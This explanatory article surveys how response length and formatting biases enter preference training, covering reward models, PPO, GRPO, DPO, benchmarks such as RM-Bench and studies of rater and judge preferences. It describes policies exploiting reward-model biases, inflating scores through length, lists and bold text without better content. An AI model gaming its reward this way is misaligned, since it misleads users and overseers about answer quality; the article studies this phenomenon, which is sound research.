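# How much of the gain from preference training comes from response length and formatting

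## How preference training works and where length and formatting enter

Preference training is a late stage in building an AI assistant, in which developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of two answers is better. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, then learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers. The imitation step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and preference training starts from the resulting SFT model. OpenAI set out what became the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Newer systems add stages that reward correct answers in mathematics and code, but they still use preference judgments. The Chinese reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for instance,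 went through a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Human and AI raters both tend to favour longer answers and answers with more lists, bold text and headers. Researchers use "length bias" to mean a preference for longer or shorter answers beyond what quality justifies, and "format bias" to mean the same kind of preference about layout. A model trained on their judgments can raise its scores by giving better answers or by giving longer, more tidily formatted ones, and a single score doesn't show how much each contributed.

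### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of which a rater has marked as better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different contractor could have preferred the other answer in many of the pairs.

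Other projects show raters two answers side by side. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes a common five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" that allows a tie, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic with no tie option. Developers usually reduce ratings on either scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Both answers may be wrong, with the chosen one only less so. Many teams now use AI raters to save money, and the mix of human and AI judgments behind the leading models is not public.

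A reward model turns these pairs into scores. It is typically a copy of the SFT model in which an output of one number replaces the layer that predicts words. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

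Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over the pairs. This changes the scores a lot for pairs where the rejected response scores higher, and very little where the chosen response already leads by a wide margin.

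The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding five points to every answer to a prompt would change no probability, so a reward of 3.1 means nothing by itself. The difference is a single number, whatever went into it. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that one score has to combine, along with the rater's culture and the on-screen interface.

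### Training against the reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Its task is to produce answers that the reward model scores highly without drifting too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty. It takes the log ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the policy's own answers. The penalty is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar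 to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, works in a loop. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty at each token. A separate value model predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the answer. PPO then makes tokens more likely if the outcome was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse. It also clips each update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved more than a set fraction (a fifth, for InstructGPT) in the favoured direction. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that PPO requires holding four models in memory at once.

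GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper) and uses the group as its own yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ receives the same value $A_i$, which is positive if the answer scored above the group average and negative if it scored below. GRPO applies the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. Its original formula also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's number of tokens, which itself affects length.

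Best-of-N does not train the policy. The model writes N answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared this with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning both improved and degraded answers more slowly as KL distance from the starting model grew. The relation between the reward model's score and a stand-in for the true score was similar under both methods. If a reward model gives lists higher scores, that bias should therefore appear under best-of-N too, with much less compute.

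DPO does away with the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues began from it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

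$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The remaining term is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference probability. It is higher for answers whose probability has increased more under the policy relative to the reference model. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the pairs. Each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up relative to the rejected one's, and weights pairs more heavily when the implicit reward still ranks them incorrectly.

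### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. One answer is "100 °C, or 212 °F". The other gives the same information with a bold header, a bullet for each figure and a closing sentence that repeats both. The rewards and percentages that follow are invented for illustration, but the formulas are the ones above.

A preference for the second answer, the list, can first enter through the raters. Their instructions may discourage it. OpenAI's guidance for the final evaluations of InstructGPT, for example, counted "overly long or rambling answers" as unhelpful. A careful rater might also call the pair a tie. But OpenAI dropped ties when it trained the reward model, so the training data left out judgments of no difference and counted a slight preference as a full vote. On a scale with no tie option, even indifferent raters have to pick. Suppose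 60 of every 100 recorded votes go to the list.

To reproduce those votes under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model needs a score gap of $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41 points. The reward model can also develop this lean when the raters of this pair don't have it. If the better answers elsewhere in the data happen to be longer, length predicts the label, and the reward model may apply that pattern to the pair about boiling water. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper on a Russian-language model, reports a similar effect, in which an imbalance in length between chosen and rejected answers appeared to make the reward model favour answers of a particular length.

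Training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose the short answer and the list are the only two possible answers, and the SFT model gives the short one nine times out of ten. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the list by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A 60–40 preference for the list therefore moves the odds from nine to one against it to more than six to one in favour. Real training stops well short of the exact solution but moves in the same direction. In GRPO, the size of the reward gap can have no effect, because rewards are divided by their standard deviation within the group. If a group holds two short answers with reward 2.00 and two lists with reward 2.41, their advantages are −1 and +1, and they would be the same if the gap were a tenth as large. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so the policy learns the 60–40 preference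 without a separate reward model that could be distorted, inspected or repaired.

The last place length and formatting enter is evaluation. Many benchmarks use an AI judge, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one, and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, a 2023 version of GPT-4 both wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*). If the judge shares the raters' preference, the trained policy beats the SFT model on the boiling-water question and its win rate rises, even though its answer is no more informative.

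### What a preference for the longer answer can mean

The boiling-water pair is artificial because its two answers were designed to have the same content. In real data, a longer answer usually differs in several ways at once, and readers may prefer it for at least three reasons: the extra length may carry useful information, they may like the presentation itself, or they may mistake length for quality. Cutting length removes something of value to the reader in the first two cases and, if anything, helps the reader in the third.

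There is decent evidence that information, and not just length, matters to at least one judge. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same instructions under different prompts and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times over lost to a single copy, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. This result calls for some caution because the team measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, and readers do not always want an unpredictable sentence. Still, not every link between length and preference is an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for length but leaves open whether the right correlation is zero, since people often favour detail and sometimes ask for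 it.

Lambert argues that style is part of what makes an answer valuable and objects to dismissing preference training as "just style transfer". He gives two answers to a question about reinforcement learning from human feedback, one from an SFT model and one from the same model after DPO. The SFT answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO answer has five numbered points with bold labels, then a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Lambert describes the information as similar, which is fair, but the DPO answer also brings in inverse reinforcement learning, which the SFT answer doesn't mention, so an example chosen to show a change of style also contains some change of substance.

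Length can be a false signal of quality. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who are judging quickly. In an example from the paper by Hu and colleagues, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 as judge chose a very long answer about context and nuance, while human voters chose a much shorter one. *BiasReducer* (2026) proposes a way to reduce such biases in reward models. As a test, it draws 1,000 pairs from votes on Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers, to study cases in which people preferred the shorter or less formatted answer.

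In principle, one could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If raters still prefer the long answer after its facts are condensed to the short answer's length, they wanted the information. If the preference disappears when only the layout is removed, with the facts and length unchanged, it depended on the layout. Giving raters time to read and check both answers would then show whether they stand by their choice. Liking a layout and mistaking it for quality are the hardest to tell apart, because both lead to the same choice until raters check the answers.

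A reward score cannot show how much of a gain comes from length and formatting. Suppose an answer formatted as a list scores 0.41 points higher than another answer. The difference could come from information, layout, or an impression of thoroughness. In each case the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the list wins 60% of comparisons, and it fits the same votes equally well. Further optimisation does not separate these causes either. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for the true preferences and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The true gain, as measured by the large model, grew roughly with the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Once the KL budget exceeds that logarithm, a policy's score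 on the small model can keep rising without any improvement on the large one. Because the large model is itself a reward model, even a gain on its score could come from length.

Win rates have the same weakness, and the judge may also share the bias under study. For this reason, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) relied mainly on other measures. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to give richly detailed, relevant and logical answers and compared these with its ordinary answers on AlpacaEval. Its win rate rose from 50% to 70% without any training. The same model wrote both sets, so the 20-point gain came entirely from how it answered, but the win rate doesn't show how much came from added substance and how much from added bulk.

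## What raters prefer and what reward models learn from it

### The tilt in the preference data

A crude test for length bias in a preference dataset is to predict that the longer answer is always preferred. If length and preference were unrelated, this rule would be right half the time. Singhal and colleagues tested it on three public datasets and found it was right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

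The labels in these datasets were produced in different ways. For WebGPT, people compared pairs of answers to open-ended questions. Stack consists of technical questions from the StackExchange forums, and the chosen answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD used no raters. A language model wrote both answers, and the rejected one came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". RLCD shows the largest preference for longer answers of the three, so that preference reflects how a language model writes when asked for unhelpful text. WebGPT, where people compared answers side by side, shows the smallest, at 55.7%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a lead of only 0.23 points for the longer answer.

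*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared winning and losing answers in several larger datasets. In about 50,000 votes by Arena users, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, a difference of 20%. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 picked the winners, the averages were 325 and 239 words, a difference of 36%. People and GPT-4 both favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's preference was usually stronger, but people's was stronger for exclamation marks, which appeared in 18.5% of the answers they preferred and 15.8% of those they rejected, compared with 23.3% and 21.8% for GPT-4. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

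This comparison between people and GPT-4 is loose because they judged different answers to different prompts. The AlpacaEval data compare 258 models with a GPT-4 reference answer, and a weak model that writes short answers may lose because its answers are worse, not because they are short. The judge's instructions may also matter. In UltraFeedback, another dataset with GPT-4 labels, winning answers were 13% longer than losing ones, a smaller gap than in the human votes. GPT-4 had scored those answers separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reduced the influence of format.

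### Votes on answers as models write them

Stronger assistants tend to write longer and tidier answers, so a raw average attributes some of the effect of their quality to presentation. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, reduced this problem in an analysis of about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous assistants. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with one term for each assistant's average quality and further terms for differences in presentation.

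When bold text was the only feature in the analysis, an answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival in bold text had 27% higher odds of winning. Adding headers, lists, emojis and code blocks to the analysis lowered that figure to 19%, and adding length and several measures of language lowered it to 11%, which would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. The estimate for lists fell from 17% to under 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Long answers contain more bold text and more lists, so we can't tell from the votes which of these a voter responded to.

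Length was separately associated with winning, with 8% higher odds per standard deviation. The association was much stronger among short answers (45%) than among long ones (6%), as one would expect if voters mainly wanted answers to be long enough. The association for bold text was weaker in conversations of several turns (3%) than after a single question (16%). People who read more of an assistant's writing may care less about its layout, or users who choose to continue a conversation may differ in other ways.

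Zilinskas and colleagues do not call these associations a bias. Their method controls for each assistant's average quality, but an assistant may use more bold text when it has more to say.

Liu (2026) trained a simple classifier on 98,000 Arena votes, using 11 surface features, including word count, bold text and reading level, and no information about meaning. Given one win and one loss at random, the classifier ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, that figure dropped to 58.5%, and the weight on word count fell by 76%. Much of the apparent preference for longer responses therefore came from stronger models writing more. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models, but 58.5% is too close to chance to support that claim.

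Even when raters genuinely prefer longer answers, those answers may not be better in the ways that matter most in a given field. In clinical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, but that answers that were more preferred tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a grading rubric.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

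Votes on rewritten answers allow a more controlled test than votes on natural ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered 100 short questions from Arena. It then rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, for instance by turning prose into a list, and rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. Because both versions in a pair are rewrites, side effects of the rewriting should cancel out. Three online participants judged each pair, and the majority decided.

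In 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which several widely used reward models were trained on, an answer with a list was chosen 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. The correlation between lists and human choices was substantially higher in the rewritten pairs, where both answers were meant to have the same content. People seem to like lists for their own sake, at least in answers to one-sentence questions.

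For length, the correlation hardly changed between the two kinds of data. The length rewrites also isolate length less well than the list rewrites isolate list formatting. In the published example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that adds details about 30 minutes of daily jogging or cycling, resistance training and cortisol. A participant who preferred the longer version could have been responding to the extra detail.

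*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated padding from content more carefully, though with AI judges instead of people. In 50 pairs, the judges compared an answer with a copy that added elaboration but no new facts. In another 25, they compared a complete answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that judges on quality should call the first kind of pair a tie or slightly favour the original, and should pick the complete answer in the second. Three of the judges favoured the padded copy, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. They also picked the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, but this doesn't show that they were judging quality, because a judge that looked only at length would have done the same.

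### From a mild tilt to a strong correlation

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their three datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They then sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured how strongly reward correlated with length within each set.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | How often the longer answer is the chosen one | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length, same prompt |
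|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human comparisons | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Contrasting prompts to a language model | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that reward rises in a straight line with length, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in reward that length accounts for, which is roughly half on WebGPT, 30% on Stack and 45% on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer answer.

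The 55.7% and 0.72 figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a before and an after. A reward model that added a thousandth of a point per word and ignored everything else would have a correlation of exactly 1 between reward and length, but its predicted preference for the longer answer could still be tiny. The high correlation means that little besides length separates the rewards when one model answers the same prompt eight times. Best-of-N and GRPO compare samples like these, so even small differences in reward can affect the outcome if nothing else varies.

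The labels' bias toward longer answers cannot be the only cause of the correlation between length and reward, since WebGPT has the weakest bias and the strongest correlation. Balancing the RLCD data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

To look for other causes, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training. They trained each reward model for five passes over its data and, from the second pass on, recorded the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. They call this difference the model's confidence in the pair. It is negative when the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, contrary to the label.

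Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs throughout, so the reward models barely learned to tell the two answers apart. The team then grouped the pairs by average confidence and applied the longer-answer rule to each group. The chosen answer was usually longer in groups with high confidence and shorter in groups with strongly negative confidence, where the reward model had confidently ranked the longer answer first and got the pair wrong. Between these extremes, the rule's accuracy rose almost in proportion to confidence, most cleanly on WebGPT.

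Low confidence is not necessarily a fault, since raters often disagree and a reward model should score two responses equally when raters are evenly split between them. The confident errors are better evidence of what the reward models learned. If the models had learned several features of good answers, their worst mistakes should have had several causes, but in the overwhelming majority of them the models favored the longer response.

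Singhal and colleagues infer that reward models develop a length bias because they can learn little else from most pairs. A rater may have preferred an answer for its accuracy, which is harder to detect from the text than length. A small number of easy pairs in which the longer answer wins can therefore shape the scores for all the rest. Removing the easiest pairs from RLCD and retraining did not lead the model to learn subtler features from the remaining pairs, and its confidence clustered even more tightly around zero.

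These were small models from 2023, although reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate. The direction of the bias also depends on the data. When the same team trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correlation with length was about −0.3. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so brevity was an easy way to predict harmlessness in that dataset.

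### Identical answers with and without a format feature

Correlations cannot rule out that longer or more formatted answers were better. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested preference models on pairs of answers with the same content. They collected answers from seven language models to prompts from Arena, kept those that contained a given feature, and made a copy of each with the feature removed. This gave 200 pairs per feature. The table shows how often each preference model favoured the version that still had the feature, with ties counting as half.

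| Preference model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as AI judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic, a language model trained to judge | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model, which compares two answers directly | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
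| FsfairX, a standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM, FsfairX after further training against other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several scores | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr, a DPO model judged by its implicit reward | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

With 200 pairs, a result within about seven points of 50% could be chance. Six of the seven models clearly favour bold text. They differ on the other features, sometimes in direction. FsfairX scores an answer lower for its emojis in 85% of pairs, while Skywork-Critic almost always favours them. Training against other biases made OffsetBias-RM favour bold text less than FsfairX does, but lists more.

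The differences partly follow the training data. FsfairX was trained on a mixture of 700,000 pairs in which exclamation marks were slightly less common in winning answers, and it gives lower scores to answers that use them. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, where winning and losing answers differ less in format, and it shows no preference for bold text or lists.

These percentages measure how often a reward model favours a feature, but not by how much. FsfairX could favour bold text in 95.5% of pairs by adding only a hundredth of a point for it, and a bonus that small would rarely decide between answers of different quality.

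A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how little data it takes to create such a preference. They started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and deleted every pair that contained the feature under study. A reward model trained on the remainder favoured lists in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the chosen one had a list. When these made up 0.14% of the data, the model favoured lists in 71.5% of test pairs. At 0.7%, which is at most about 500 pairs, the figure was 77.5%. For bold text, the same 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

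Each added pair gave an unusually clear signal, because only the list could explain the label. Real preference data are messier, so a 0.7% share of list-heavy winners in an ordinary dataset would presumably have less effect. Still, the result fits Singhal and colleagues' account, in which a few easy pairs affect training more than many ambiguous ones do.

Zhang and colleagues treat a model as unbiased at 50%. That standard is right only if readers are indifferent to the feature, but the test included no human judgments. Some readers find a page easier to scan when key terms are in bold, and removing a link takes away a way to check the answer.

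Bharadwaj and colleagues had human judgments for their rewritten pairs, which they also scored with four reward models trained on the Skywork collection. On lists, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, and they favoured the list version about as often as people did. Their preference for lists is therefore close to accurate by the human standard, although it would count as a severe format bias by the 50% standard.

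For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, and the disagreement over length was also substantial. Across all five features in the study (length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery), people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated versions, with an average correlation of −0.12, while a strong reward model favoured them, with an average of +0.36. The models behaved very differently from one feature to another, so these averages are a poor guide to length alone. The AI judges in the study (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness.

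### When the longer answer is wrong

A preference for lists or detail does little harm when two answers are equally good, but more when it outweighs an error. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how often this happens. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

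RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown (headers, bold text and lists). Human annotators checked the chat answers, while unit tests and known solutions determined which code and mathematics answers were correct. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine combinations, which are divided into three scores. Normal accuracy covers the three pairs in which both answers have the same style, easy accuracy the three in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy the three in which the incorrect answer does.

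Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best overall of nearly 40 reward models, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. The facts in the answers are the same at every difficulty, so the 42-point drop from easy to hard comes from style. On hard comparisons, the model scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, well below the 50% expected by chance. One model in the top 20, the DPO model SOLAR-10.7B, did better on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%).

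RM-Bench is a severe test in that its chat portion pairs concise correct answers averaging 40 tokens with detailed incorrect ones averaging 406. A reader might find a long answer with one mistake more useful than a single bare sentence, so scoring the long answer higher is sometimes defensible. That argument does not apply to mathematics and code, where the incorrect answer gives the wrong result or fails its tests.

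*BiasReducer* reports 2026 scores for five reward models before any correction. Their hard accuracy ranged from 44.6% to 60.0% and averaged 52.5%. This average is weak evidence of progress since 2024 because it pools all pairs, and a third of them concern safety, where the models average 84.7%. They average 40.9% in mathematics, 32.4% in code and 26.1% in chat, which means that in roughly three out of four hard chat comparisons, they gave the higher reward to the more elaborate answer with factual errors. Weighting the four subjects equally, as RM-Bench originally did, lowers the overall average to 46.0%.

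Two of the five models, RM-Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B, were already in the 2024 results. The second-generation Skywork model does better than its predecessor despite being much smaller, scoring 54.9% with equal weights, but it still scores only 31.5% in chat. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several recent reward models penalise length rather than favouring it.

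### When people preferred the shorter answer

RM-Bench relies on answers that a language model rewrote and on errors that researchers planted or selected. Arena-StyleConflict, the test set that accompanies *BiasReducer*, uses unedited answers and real votes. *BiasReducer* starts with a release of 140,000 Arena votes and keeps English, single-turn conversations without code in which the user picked a clear winner. From these, it samples 1,000 pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much Markdown formatting.

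The five unedited reward models agreed with the voters in 32.8% of cases on average, ranging from 20.3% for RM-Mistral-7B to 50.7% for InternLM2-7B. The Skywork model, which had the best hard accuracy of the five on RM-Bench, agreed with the voters in only 22.9% of cases. Spotting an error behind an elaborate layout and predicting when a person will prefer the plainer answer appear to be separate abilities.

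The set contains only pairs in which people voted for the shorter answer, which limits what the scores mean. A reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%, and one that always picked the longer would score 0%, whatever the answers contained. If people preferred the longer answer in 60% of all Arena pairs with this kind of length gap, a model that always picked the longer one would be right on 60% of those pairs but on none of the pairs in this set.

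Selecting pairs by their outcome also picks up votes that most other users would not have cast. A reward model that correctly predicts the majority will get those pairs wrong, so a perfect score is not a sensible target. The average of 32.8% means that when a voter chose the shorter answer, most of these reward models still tended to favour the longer one, not that they misjudge two thirds of all Arena comparisons. Measuring how much of that tendency is length bias would require a second set of pairs with the same differences in length and formatting, but in which the longer answer won.

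## How training amplifies length and formatting

Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy can change the length and layout of its answers more easily than it can improve their content. PPO and GRPO reinforce differences among answers that the policy already produces. If a model does not know a fact, none of its sampled answers will state it, so training cannot reinforce it. But eight answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, and some may contain a list when others don't. In the WebGPT experiment described earlier, length accounted for about half the variation in reward within such sets. Changes in length and layout also carry over between prompts. Learning the boiling point of water helps with very few prompts, but training that makes lists more likely on one question tends to make them more likely on others, so small updates from thousands of prompts add up.

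The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because extra length is cheap. Suppose an SFT model has a 20% chance of stopping after each sentence, so that its answers average five sentences. Cutting that chance to 10% doubles the average to ten. If the policy otherwise writes exactly as the SFT model would, the KL divergence between them is

$$10 \times \left[0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right] \approx 0.37$$

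The bracket is the divergence at a single stopping decision, and an answer has ten such decisions on average. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, doubling the length adds a KL penalty of about 0.015 reward points. The stopping probabilities here are invented. For comparison, the reward of Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy rose by 0.70 points during PPO.

### Longer answers under PPO

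Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on each of their three datasets, using the reward model for that dataset. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Answers in the preference data | SFT model | After PPO | Increase during PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 169 | 100 | 230 | 130% |
| Stack | 236 | 203 | 257 | 27% |
| RLCD | 45 | 59 | 94 | 59% |

All three policies ended up writing longer answers than the average in the preference data, so the reward models were scoring text unlike much of their training data. The increase was smallest on Stack, where the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

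The team then modified PPO to see whether length would still rise. Tripling the KL coefficient shortened the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but left RLCD answers slightly longer than under standard PPO (97 tokens against 94). Rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation gave averages of 128 tokens on WebGPT, 249 on Stack and 82 on RLCD. Penalising length in the reward, or leaving long answers out of the updates, often stopped the reward from rising. In every run that raised the reward, the policy still wrote longer answers than the SFT model, and its final reward was lower than under standard PPO.

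Singhal and colleagues conclude that answers grew longer mainly because of the reward models. The Stack results support this, because when the team balanced the lengths in the preference data before training the reward model, PPO produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with the SFT model's 203. On RLCD, reward remained strongly correlated with length even after balancing, and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82.

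### From planted pairs to the trained policy

After using planted pairs to raise a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, Zhang and colleagues tested how such preferences affect trained policies. For the main policy experiments, they used a reward model with two planted preferences, from 0.7% of pairs favouring bold text and 1.4% favouring lists. They added more list pairs because the preference for bold text tended to dominate when the amounts were equal. This reward model favoured bold text in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%.

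The first experiment used the reward model with planted pairs for best-of-N, to pick among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As N grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with a reward model that had no planted pairs.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already uses a lot of formatting, so the team switched to an SFT model that uses less to compare training methods. In offline DPO, the SFT model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and drew each round's answers from the latest policy. PPO also scored answers from the current policy throughout training. Iterative DPO and PPO are called online methods because they collect new answers from the policy as it changes.

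| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration: online methods keep generating new answers during training and so exploit the reward model's biases more efficiently. The SFT model's formatting rates suggest how this works. If its five answers to a prompt were independent, fewer than 2% of prompts would have even one answer with bold text, and offline DPO could learn nothing about bold text from the other prompts. After its first round, iterative DPO used about as much formatting as offline DPO did after all 60,000 prompts. If 4.2% of answers had bold text, about 19% of prompts would have at least one such answer, so the reward model could favour bold text on many more prompts in the next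 round. About 79% of prompts would already have had at least one list among the SFT model's answers, which may be why online training increased lists much less than bold text.

Fresh answers may be only part of the explanation. The team updated the reference model at every round of iterative DPO, so the KL penalty no longer tied the policy to the original SFT model. PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Both choices left the online policies freer to change. The online policies also improved more on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% for the SFT model to 21.4% with offline DPO, 28.8% with PPO and 33.1% with iterative DPO. That measure corrects for length but not for bold text or lists, so some of the gain could come from formatting.

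Models can also learn to format this heavily from ordinary preference data, without planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured two published models that other teams had trained on such data, starting from the same SFT model. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The one trained with PPO used bold text in only 7.9% but lists in 57.4%.

### Why DPO's implicit reward depends on length

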